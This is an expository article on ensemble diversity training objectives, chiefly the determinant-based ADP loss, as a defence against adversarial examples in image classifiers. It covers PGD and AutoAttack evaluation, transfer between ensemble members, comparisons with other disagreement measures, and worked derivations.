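# Ensemble diversity objectives for adversarial robustness, and why they are hard to optimise with many classes

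## Adversarial examples, ensembles and transfer between members

An ensemble of neural networks is a classifier that averages the predictions of several member networks. An ensemble diversity objective is an extra term in the training loss that rewards the members for differing measurably from one another. Researchers have long used diversity to raise the ordinary accuracy of ensembles. Since the late 2010s, several groups have also used it to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. They hope that an alteration aimed at one member will leave the others unaffected, so that the average prediction stays correct.

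### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

A classifier over L classes takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1) and returns a probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Suppose its answer on x is the true class y. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call a second input x′ adversarial if the classifier's answer on x′ is not y and x′ is within distance ε of x. The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε is the attacker's budget.

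Two distances are commonly used to measure a perturbation. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The usual ℓ∞ budget for these images is 8/255, or about 0.031, and an attacker may change every number by that much at once. The resulting perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could instead change three numbers from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the norm and the budget ε.

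Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the total shifts by ε times the number of values times the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight size, although no single value has moved by more than 0.031. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

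Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't, and must either query the model and use its outputs or craft adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target.

### PGD step by step

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark. It searches for a perturbation that makes the model's loss on the true class as large as possible. With an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

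1. Start from a random point within ε of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α · sign(∇ loss(x^t, y))), where Π is the projection (the pulling back in step 4). With an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient rather than its sign, and the projection shortens δ to length ε if it is longer than that. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

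### Robust accuracy and how it misleads

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε. It is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, since a stronger attack at the same ε might cause more errors.

PGD can be too weak. Croce and Hein showed that one cause is the gradient of the usual loss rounding to zero when a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, which leaves the attack with no direction to step in. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's outputs. The others are FAB, another white-box attack, and Square Attack, a black-box search with 5,000 queries. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly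 under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but two.

A model with gradient masking looks robust because gradient attacks fail to converge, even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. They also listed warning signs of masking, including black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, attacks with a single large step that beat those with many small steps, and attacks that sometimes fail even with an unlimited budget.

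AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier that combines predictions from several layers of one network. It kept about 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. They then replaced the defence's unusual rule for combining predictions with a plain mean, attacked that version, and used the resulting adversarial examples against the original. This, together with some averaging over the defence's randomness, reduced robust accuracy to 11%.

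The defence that has best survived such scrutiny is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a two-level problem of choosing the parameters that minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss an attacker can reach within the budget. In practice, this means running PGD on each batch of images and training on the output. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against PGD, and Athalye and colleagues found no gradient masking in it. However, adversarial training requires a larger network and leads to more mistakes on unaltered images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, give these drawbacks as a reason to try diversity instead, because members that are fragile in different ways might keep their clean accuracy and still protect one another.

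### The ensemble and its loss

Write K for the number of members and F^k(x) for the list of L probabilities that member k returns. The ensemble's prediction, as Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, define it, is the plain average

F(x) = (1/K) · (F^1(x) + … + F^K(x)).

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, one badly fooled member can make it wrong even if a majority vote would be right. Suppose there are two classes, two members give the true class a probability of 0.6, and an attack has driven the third member's probability for it down to 0.05. Two of the three members are right, but the average for the true class is 0.42, so the ensemble is wrong.

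Each member's ordinary training loss is its cross-entropy, −log F^k_y(x), where F^k_y(x) is the probability that member k gives to the true class. The simplest loss for the whole ensemble is the sum of the K members' cross-entropies. Pang and colleagues point out that minimising this sum is equivalent to training each member alone, because the members share no parameters and each term in the sum depends on only one member. A diversity term depends on several members jointly, so adding one makes the gradient for each member depend on what the others predict.

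### Transfer and the transfer table

An adversarial example transfers when it was made against one member and also fools another. *TRS* (2021) defines this for a single input x with correct class y. The attacker alters x to make x′, an adversarial example against member i. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do, x′ transfers to member j if both members classify x as y and neither classifies x′ as y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance, and x′ transfers if both members classify x as y and x′ as t. Without the condition on x, member j's ordinary mistakes would count as transfer.

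Untargeted adversarial examples transfer between models much more easily than targeted ones. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports work on large image models in which untargeted examples transferred readily but targeted ones rarely kept their target label. This matters for an ensemble that averages its members' predictions, because the average can still be right when members are fooled into different wrong classes. Suppose an attack makes each of three members assign 0.4 to the true class, 0.5 to a different wrong class, and 0.05 to each of the other two members' wrong classes. Every member is wrong, but the average gives 0.4 to the true class and 0.2 to each wrong one, so the ensemble is right. If all three had put their 0.5 on the same wrong class, the ensemble would have been wrong too. This is part of the appeal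 of adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), an objective from Pang and colleagues that rewards members for disagreeing about the wrong classes.

Researchers usually collect transfer rates in a K by K table, like the invented one below for three members. Each row shows which member the attacker used to make the examples, and each column shows which member the attacker tested them on.

| Made against | Fools member 1 | Fools member 2 | Fools member 3 |
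|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Member 2 | 55% | 100% | 25% |
| Member 3 | 30% | 35% | 100% |

If all three members classify the clean inputs correctly and each row covers 100 successful attacks, 60 of the 100 examples that fool member 1 also fool member 2, and 20 also fool member 3. The table need not be symmetric. The diagonal is 100% only because the rows leave out failed attacks; in a table that counts every attempt, it gives the white-box success rate. A common one-number summary of transfer within an ensemble is the mean of the off-diagonal entries, here 37.5%.

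Such a table compares members two at a time, so its top row shows only that between 0 and 20 examples fool all three members.

The entries in a transfer table also depend on the attack. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples against ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and tested them on other networks. A plain iterative attack, in effect PGD without the random start, fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. GRA, a later attack, reached 84.6% and 46.3% with the same source network and budget. A low entry may therefore be due to a weak attack or to a real difference between models.

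### The argument for diversity

The case for diversity objectives rests on four premises, which the papers in this field tend to run together:

1. Independently trained networks share weaknesses, so adversarial examples transfer between them.
2. An extra training term can make the members of an ensemble differ.
3. Members that differ in this way share fewer adversarial examples.
4. An ensemble with little transfer between its members is robust.

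Premise 1 has good support. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained twelve networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with different random seeds and averaged them. Adversarial examples designed against the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%. Examples designed against a single member still gave it 87.9%, so using different seeds provided almost no protection. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found a geometric reason in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Adversarial perturbations fill a space of about 25 dimensions around an input, two models share a significant fraction of that space, and their decision boundaries lie close together in every direction the researchers measured. The paper also constructs cases where adversarial examples do not transfer, so premises 2 and 3 remain possible.

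Those two premises are separate because networks can differ in many ways, and a term that increases one kind of difference may leave the shared weaknesses unchanged. Premise 4 is a further step, and Yang and colleagues claim it mainly for black-box attackers, who must rely on transfer. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the ensemble's average directly and look for a perturbation that works on enough members at once.

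Work from 2017 gave early reason to doubt that last step. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each, and measured the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation they needed.

One combination, feature squeezing, compares a classifier's outputs on an image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. On MNIST the attackers needed a perturbation of 4.76 to defeat the combination, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone, but on CIFAR-10 they needed only 0.601, compared with 0.945. They succeeded on every image in both sets.

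Another defence, closer to a diversity ensemble, combines a general classifier with specialists that each handle a subset of the classes. It assumes that no attacker could fool all of them together. He et al. got every relevant classifier to predict, with high confidence, the same wrong class, which they had chosen. They needed a perturbation only 6% larger than for a single network.

He and colleagues also combined three detectors of adversarial examples that different groups had designed separately. The perturbation needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three, which was still too small to see. They suspected that transfer between detectors was the reason, and their results partly support this. Examples made against either of the two stronger detectors evaded the other 43% to 51% of the time, but examples made against the weakest detector evaded the other two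 only 21% and 18% of the time. Despite this lower transfer, attackers who optimised against all three detectors together still defeated the combination.

Nobody had trained the components of these combinations to avoid one another's weaknesses, so the results do not settle premises 2 and 3. He et al. advised designers to choose components that make up for each other's weaknesses, and a diversity objective is an attempt to train such components.

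## The determinant of the members' wrong-class predictions

ADP adds two terms to the ordinary loss of an ensemble. The first is the logarithm of a determinant that measures how differently the members spread their probability over the wrong classes. The second is the entropy of the averaged prediction, without which the determinant term is ineffective.

### From predictions to a volume

For a training input x with true class y, Pang and colleagues compute the determinant in four steps:

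1. Take each member's probability vector F^k(x) and delete the entry for y. The L − 1 numbers that remain are the member's wrong-class predictions.
2. Divide them by the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is a vector v^k of ℓ2 length 1.
3. Form the Gram matrix G, a K by K table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of v^i and v^j. Since both vectors have length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them, and the diagonal is all 1s.
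4. Take the determinant of G.

The determinant equals the squared volume of the slanted box that has the K vectors as its edges. For two members, that is the squared area of a parallelogram. It is 1 if the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles to each other) and 0 if they are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. It can't exceed 1, because it is the product of the eigenvalues of G, which are non-negative and add up to K, and that product is largest when each eigenvalue is 1.

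With two members, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Suppose there are four classes, and the first member splits its wrong-class probability into shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while the second splits its own into 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The squared lengths are 0.66 and 0.54 and the inner product is 0.59, so c = 0.59/√(0.66 × 0.54) ≈ 0.988. The determinant is about 0.023, and its natural logarithm is about −3.76. If the second member's shares are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 instead, c falls to 0.17/0.66 ≈ 0.258, the determinant rises to about 0.934, and the logarithm rises to about −0.07.

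A member's v^k depends only on the proportions in which it divides probability among the wrong classes. A member that gives the true class 0.9 and one that gives it 0.6 have the same v^k if those proportions match, because step 2 cancels the difference.

The logarithm makes the term most sensitive when members nearly agree. Widening the angle by one degree raises the log-determinant about 24 times as much for the first pair as for the second. The log-determinant falls without limit as two members' shares become identical.

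With three or more members, the determinant also detects redundancy that no single pair reveals. Suppose three members have wrong-class shares of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). No two are identical, but the third is the average of the first two, so the three vectors lie in one plane and the determinant is 0.

### Determinantal point processes

Pang and colleagues took this measure from the theory of determinantal point processes (DPPs), which are probability distributions over the subsets of a fixed pool of items. A DPP gives a higher probability to a subset whose items differ from one another. Pang and colleagues cite the monograph *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012), which uses the example of a DPP that gives a higher probability to a page of search results covering several aspects of a query than to one repeating the most popular aspect.

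The idea comes from physics. *DiverseFlow* (2025) recounts that it was originally called "fermion processes", after the particles that obey the Pauli exclusion principle, under which no two can occupy the same state. The determinant similarly rules out drawing two identical items. They give the matrix two identical rows, so its determinant is zero, and so is the probability of drawing both.

*Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) gives each item i a positive quality score q_i and a feature vector of length 1. The probability of a subset is proportional to the product of its items' q_i², multiplied by the determinant of the Gram matrix of their feature vectors. The determinant is larger when the feature vectors are less similar, so subsets of high-quality, dissimilar items are more probable.

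ADP keeps only the second factor, because normalising the wrong-class predictions amounts to setting every quality score to 1. The cross-entropy terms in the loss keep each member accurate. A DPP samples a subset of items whose vectors are fixed, whereas ADP always uses all K members and changes their vectors during training.

The closest analogue is therefore a fixed-size DPP. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) describes using one to pick s representative columns from a large matrix. Drawing s columns with probability proportional to their squared volume is the same as drawing from a fixed-size DPP on the Gram matrix of all the columns.

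Researchers had used DPPs as training terms before ADP. *On the Generalization Error Bounds of Neural Networks* (Xie, Deng and Xing, 2015) reviews work that used DPPs, or the angles between components, to stop the parts of a single model from duplicating one another. In ADP, Pang and colleagues applied the determinant to the outputs of whole networks.

### Why ADP ignores the true class

Older definitions of ensemble diversity compare the members' errors, so they include each member's prediction for the true class. This suits weak classifiers, which make many mistakes and do better as a group when those mistakes differ. But deep networks classify most of their training data correctly, and Pang and colleagues argue that pushing them to make different errors would lose more accuracy than it gained. The determinant leaves out the true class y, so it can reach 1 even when all K members give y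 their highest probability.

Their other reason concerns the attack. The classes other than y are the ones an adversarial example can land in. If the members disagree about which wrong class is the most plausible, Pang and colleagues expect an input that fools one of them to be less likely to fool the rest. (They also considered Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of disagreement, and rejected it.)

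Pang and colleagues call the remaining numbers "non-maximal predictions", but their formula removes the true class, whether or not it has the highest probability. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined ADP and twelve other defences, describes the step as removing the class with the highest probability. The two classes are the same only when a member classifies the training input correctly.

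### The full loss

For one training input, the ADP loss is

loss(x, y) = Σ_k [−log F^k_y(x)] − α · H(F(x)) − β · log det G(x).

The first term is the sum of the members' cross-entropies. The ensemble entropy, H(F) = −Σ_j F_j log F_j, is 0 when the averaged prediction puts all its probability on one class and log L when it gives every class equal probability. The weights α and β are non-negative, and the minus signs mean that training pushes both the entropy and the determinant up. Pang and colleagues set α = 2 and β = 0.5 in their main experiments.

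At β = 0.5 the determinant term can be much larger than the cross-entropy. The penalty is 1.88 for the nearly identical pair in the example above and 0.03 for the dissimilar pair. Two members that each give the true class a probability of 0.9 have a combined cross-entropy of only 0.21.

Some later papers misstate this loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* gives the squared volume without the logarithm. *Two is Better than One* (2025) keeps the logarithm but puts a plus sign in front of β, which, taken literally, would reward members for agreeing.

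Computing G requires the outputs of all K members on the same input, so the members train together on the same batches. A member that has converged can stop training while the others continue.

### The determinant without the entropy term

Pang and colleagues worked out which predictions minimise the loss on a single input. They assumed that every network can produce any output, which reduces training to freely choosing K probability vectors.

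Their Theorem 1 covers α = 0, where the determinant is the only addition to the cross-entropy. For any β, every member then gives the true class a probability of 1 at the optimum, just as it would with no diversity term. The cross-entropy depends only on F^k_y, the probability member k gives the true class, while the determinant depends only on how the members divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes, so each term can reach its best value without affecting the other.

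For example, suppose three members each give the true class probability 1 − η and put the remaining η on wrong classes that the other two avoid. The determinant is 1 for every positive η, but the cross-entropy keeps falling as η shrinks, so training tends to push η towards 0.

Strictly speaking, the loss has no minimum at η = 0, because the wrong-class predictions are all zero there, so step 2 divides by zero and the determinant is undefined. The members can approach the one-hot prediction (probability 1 for one class and 0 for all others) but not reach it. Pang and colleagues allow for this in their proof by writing that the solution "will tend to" satisfy the one-hot equations. In practice, the determinant affects how the wrong-class probabilities are arranged but can't stop them from vanishing, and once they are tiny, their arrangement hardly affects the average.

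### The entropy term and the optimal true-class probability

The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes. Theorem 2 covers α > 0 with β = 0. At the optimum, all members give the true class the same probability, F_y, and the ensemble's average spreads the rest evenly, with (1 − F_y)/(L − 1) for each wrong class. The value of F_y solves

1/F_y = (α/K) · log[ F_y (L − 1) / (1 − F_y) ].

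Pang and colleagues derive this with Lagrange multipliers, but a balancing argument gives the same result. Moving a small amount of member k's probability from a wrong class j to the true class y lowers that member's cross-entropy at a rate of 1/F^k_y. The ensemble's average shifts by only 1/K as much, and the entropy reward falls at a rate of (α/K) · log(F_y/F_j), where F_j is the average probability for class j. At the optimum these two rates must be equal for every wrong class, so all the F_j are equal, and for every member, so all the F^k_y are equal. Substituting F_j = (1 − F_y)/(L − 1) gives the equation. Because both terms of the loss are convex in the predictions, this point is the minimum.

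On its own, the entropy term therefore acts much like label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network to give the true class slightly less than full probability. The equation also helps in choosing α. For a five-member ensemble on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Pang and colleagues calculate that α ≈ 0.61 yields a true-class probability of 0.9.

### How the members divide the wrong classes

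Theorem 2 fixes the average over the wrong classes but not each member's contribution to it, which depends on the determinant. All K members could be uniform over the wrong classes, or each could concentrate on a few.

Probabilities are never negative, so two members' wrong-class vectors are orthogonal only if no wrong class receives positive probability from both. If K divides L − 1, the members can split the wrong classes into K equal sets, one each, and still produce the uniform average that the entropy term favours. Both terms then reach their best values together, for all positive α and β (Corollary 1). Each member gives F_y to the true class, K(1 − F_y)/(L − 1) to each wrong class in its own set and nothing to the others. These wrong-class probabilities shrink as L grows.

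Take ten classes, three members and α = 2, the setting Pang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The equation becomes 1/F_y = (2/3) · log[9F_y/(1 − F_y)], and its solution is F_y ≈ 0.588. That leaves 0.412 for each member to divide among three wrong classes, or about 0.137 apiece:

| | True class | Each of wrong classes 1–3 | Each of wrong classes 4–6 | Each of wrong classes 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
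| Member 1 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

The determinant is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so β does not affect the loss here. The cross-entropies add up to 1.59 and the entropy reward is 3.17, for a total of −1.57. One-hot predictions would score 0 on both terms. The members are still correct by a wide margin, but their predictions are much smoother than in the ImageNet example, with a true-class probability of 0.59 compared with 0.9.

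The loss does not determine which member assigns probability to which wrong classes. Nine wrong classes can be divided among three members, three each, in 1,680 ways, and the loss is the same for all of them. The split may also change from one input to the next, even within a class, which is why Pang and colleagues call the method "adaptive". In their illustration, a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 on two photographs of dogs, but spreads the remaining 0.3 over car, frog and ship for one and over plane, truck and cat for the other. They see this flexibility as an advantage because a fixed split would impose an artificial relationship between classes.

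When K does not divide L − 1, the two terms conflict slightly. With five members and nine wrong classes, four members can take two classes each and the fifth can take one, which keeps their wrong-class predictions orthogonal. But if all five give the true class the same probability, the fifth member puts all its remaining probability on its one wrong class, and the average over the wrong classes is no longer uniform. Pang and colleagues expect the corollary to hold approximately when L is large.

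### Ensemble size and training time

The determinant is useful only if K ≤ L − 1. The members' vectors have L − 1 entries, and no more than L − 1 such vectors can be linearly independent. With any more members, the determinant is 0 whatever they predict, and its logarithm is undefined. On CIFAR-10 the limit is nine members. With only two classes there is one wrong class, so every member's normalised vector is the single number 1, and ADP can't be used for an ensemble. DPPs have the same restriction. *Low-Rank Factorization of Determinantal Point Processes for Recommendation* (2016) points out that a DPP gives zero probability to any set with more items than the rank of its matrix.

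Calculating the gradient of the log-determinant requires the determinant and the inverse of G, and the standard algorithms for both take time proportional to K³. Some earlier methods based on DPPs needed determinants of matrices that grew with the number of classes or hidden units. G grows only with the number of members, which is usually small.

Pang and colleagues timed training on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 images. With five members, ADP raised the time per pass through the training data from 204 to 227 seconds, or 11%. With 20 members, it raised the time from 692 to 744 seconds, or 8%. But the limit for a ten-class problem is nine members, and with 20 the determinant as defined would be exactly zero, so the second comparison shows only that the calculation adds little time. Training all the networks at once may also take more memory than training them separately, though Pang and colleagues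 note that they can be updated one after another if memory is short.

### The step from clean outputs to transfer

The theorems describe what the members predict on a clean training input x. An attacker uses a nearby input x′, where no term in the ADP loss evaluates the members. Pang and colleagues argue that disagreement about the wrong classes at x makes adversarial examples less likely to transfer. They support this with experiments, but none of their theorems involves a perturbation.

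The implication can fail. Suppose that, for inputs of this class, the true-class probabilities of the three members in the table all depend on the same weighted sum of pixel values, and that each member always divides the remaining probability equally among its own three wrong classes. The determinant is then 1 at every input, attacked or not. But lowering the weighted sum lowers all three true-class probabilities together, and once they drop below 0.25, every member is wrong. Any untargeted adversarial example against one member also fools the other two, so the transfer rate is 100% even though diversity is perfect by ADP's measure.

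In this construction, the members fall into different wrong classes, so the average stays correct until the true-class probability drops below 0.1. If that probability is a logistic function of the weighted sum, the attacker has to move the sum about 1.76 times as far to fool the ensemble as to fool a member. If all three members shared the same three wrong classes, the ensemble would fail at 0.25, as each member does. Disagreement about the wrong classes can therefore make an attack on the average harder without reducing untargeted transfer, but an attacker with a large enough budget still succeeds.

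ADP can reduce transfer only if the members also respond differently to the same perturbation, which the determinant at x does not control. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* that calculating diversity under attack exactly is NP-hard for just two networks, so no efficient general method is known. Researchers have therefore looked for other substitutes. Among the successors to ADP that *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists, some make the members' gradients orthogonal and others separate the fragile features that each member relies on.

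## Other measures of disagreement between outputs

ADP's determinant leaves out the true class, so it can rise while every member still predicts correctly. Most other measures of disagreement between outputs include the true class. For these, it matters whether the measure can rise without making a member wrong, because training will raise a rewarded measure in whatever way adds least to the rest of the loss.

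### Squared error and negative correlation

The oldest of these measures comes from regression, where each member predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose K members predict f_1 to f_K for a target t, and the ensemble predicts their mean, f̄. Then

(f̄ − t)² = (1/K) Σ_k (f_k − t)² − (1/K) Σ_k (f_k − f̄)².

For a target t, the squared error of the ensemble's mean output f̄ equals the average squared error of the members' outputs f_k minus the average squared deviation of those outputs from f̄. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) credit this error-ambiguity decomposition to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in the 1990s. It follows from writing f_k − t as (f_k − f̄) + (f̄ − t), squaring, and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

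If the target is 10 and two members predict 8 and 12, their average squared error is 4, their spread is 4, and the ensemble's error is 0. The ensemble's error equals the members' average error minus their spread, and it can't be negative, so the spread can't exceed the average error. Regression members therefore can't disagree without some of them missing the target, but their overestimates and underestimates may cancel when the ensemble averages them.

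Negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao introduced in 1999, rewards members for making errors that offset one another. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, apply it to classifiers with the reward

−Σ_k (F^k − F) · Σ_{j≠k} (F^j − F).

The deviations add up to zero, so the inner sum is −(F^k − F) and the whole reward is Σ_k ‖F^k − F‖². This is K times the spread, so negative correlation and the spread are the same measure up to scale.

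Errors in the members' probabilities cancel less freely than errors in unbounded outputs, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If one member gives the true class a probability of 0.6, no other member can give it 1.4 to compensate.

### Cross-entropy and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Cross-entropy has its own version of the decomposition. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the members' average cross-entropy minus that of the averaged prediction is (1/K) Σ_k log(F_y / F^k_y). This gap depends only on the probabilities given to the true class, so it is 0 when all members give that class the same probability, as they do at ADP's optimum, no matter how much their predictions for the wrong classes differ.

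Jensen–Shannon divergence compares whole probability vectors. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

JSD = H(F) − (1/K) Σ_k H(F^k).

It is 0 when all members agree and reaches its maximum, log K, when no two members give any probability to the same class, in which case at most one member can be right.

The table below compares the measures on two invented ensembles. Each has two members and three classes, and the first class is the true one. In ensemble A, the members predict (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), so both are right. In ensemble B, they predict (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0), so the second member is wrong.

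| Measure | A: both right | B: one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the probabilities | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| Cross-entropy gap | 0 | 0.51 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| ADP's determinant | 1 | 0 |

The first three measures can rise a little while both members are correct, but they rise much more when one is wrong. The determinant ranks the two ensembles in the opposite order.

Pang and colleagues considered Jensen–Shannon divergence for their own objective and proved that it has an awkward optimum. They subtracted λ · JSD from the members' summed cross-entropies and looked for the best predictions on a single input. If every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the optimum must satisfy, for every member k,

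1/F^k_y = (λ/K) · log[ F_y (1 − F^k_y) / (F^k_y (1 − F_y)) ].

The left side is positive, so the logarithm must be positive too, which requires F_y > F^k_y for every k. This is impossible because F_y is the average of the F^k_y. No such optimum exists, so training pushes at least one probability towards 0 or 1.

With a large λ, the loss can be lower when a member gives a wrong answer. With two members and λ = 10, the loss is 0 if both give the true class a probability of 1. If the second member instead gives the true class 0.01 and a wrong class 0.99, its cross-entropy is 4.61, but the divergence rises to 0.665, which subtracts 6.65 from the loss and brings it to −2.05. The loss is lower still, at about −2.98, if the second member gives the true class 0.075.

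A smaller weight avoids this, but the useful range is narrow. With two members and λ below about 2.9, the best predictions are still one-hot and the divergence term has no effect. By λ = 4, the second member's best prediction gives the true class a probability of only about 0.4.

Pang and colleagues blame the second term of the formula, which rewards each member for being certain of any class, right or wrong. ADP keeps the first term, the ensemble entropy, and replaces the second with the log-determinant.

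### Disagreement on random noise

Another way to protect the members' answers is to reward disagreement on images that have no right answer. The Sample Diversity term, from Mehrtens and colleagues, does this on images with uniformly random pixel values. For each noise image, they scale each member's logit vector (its outputs before conversion to probabilities) to length 1 and reward the log-determinant of the vectors' Gram matrix. They keep all L classes because noise has no true class to remove. Each training step uses as many noise images as real ones.

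They compared the term with ADP and negative correlation on ensembles of five small ResNet-20 networks, running each experiment three times. They measured accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and on copies with the most severe level of noise, blur and similar corruptions. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For separately parameterised members, the results were:

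| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity term | 93.6% | 54.3% | 2.3% | 17.0% |
| Negative correlation | 93.4% | 53.8% | 2.3% | 16.4% |
| ADP | 93.3% | 54.9% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| Sample Diversity | 93.3% | 57.9% | 2.2% | 13.4% |

Sample Diversity raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3.6 percentage points and lowered it on clean ones by 0.3 points. ADP's gain of 0.6 points is within the variation between runs, but ADP had the lowest calibration error on corrupted images. In ensembles whose members share their early layers, using both terms gave 56.0% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 54.5% for Sample Diversity alone and 53.5% for ADP alone. Replacing the noise with real photographs from another dataset lowered Sample Diversity's accuracy to 52.0%.

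The comparison is less informative about the rival methods. Negative correlation made training unstable, so Mehrtens and colleagues cut its weight to 0.00001. If the reward was computed on probabilities, that weight would let it change the loss by less than 0.0001. Such a small change can hardly explain why accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, fell from 72.6% to 62.3%. The ADP settings are also unclear. The paper gives α = 0.125 and β = 0.5 and calls them a quarter of the original values, but a quarter of Pang and colleagues' main settings would be α = 0.5 and β = 0.125.

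More importantly, the experiments tested corruptions such as blur, which are not chosen to fool a particular network, and did not measure transfer or robust accuracy. An adversarial example lies within ε of a real image, far from uniform noise, and the Sample Diversity term does not directly constrain the members there.

### Confident members and the cost of diversity

Two studies from 2023 examined whether training for output diversity helps ordinary accuracy. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles, most with four members. They added one of four terms to the usual loss: the cross-entropy gap, the variance of the members' true-class probabilities, or either of two forms of Jensen–Shannon divergence. The sign of the term's weight determined whether it rewarded or penalised diversity.

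Rewarding diversity improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It lowered accuracy in 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no statistically significant difference in another 29%. Penalising diversity left about three quarters of the large-network ensembles at least as accurate as before. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy with no diversity term and 70.2% with the strongest reward for the cross-entropy gap.

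Abe and colleagues explain this geometrically. The possible probability vectors form a simplex, whose corners are the one-hot predictions. Large networks are usually both confident and right, so their predictions cluster near the same corner. Increasing diversity then has to move at least one member's prediction away from that corner, which makes it less confident. Small networks are more often unsure or wrong, and disagreement can improve those predictions.

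Their evidence for this explanation is fairly good:

- They looked at the test images on which the reward had produced the most diversity, and found that a standard ensemble would have classified most of them correctly anyway.
- They retrained large networks with squared error, under which outputs have no corners and errors can cancel. Rewarding diversity then improved 12 of 16 ensembles.
- They softened the networks' confidence with label smoothing. This reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell as diversity rose.

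The corner argument does not apply to the determinant, which can equal 1 no matter how close the members' outputs are to the corner. It does apply to ADP's entropy term, but at the optimum that term lowers every member's confidence equally, so all the members can still predict the correct class.

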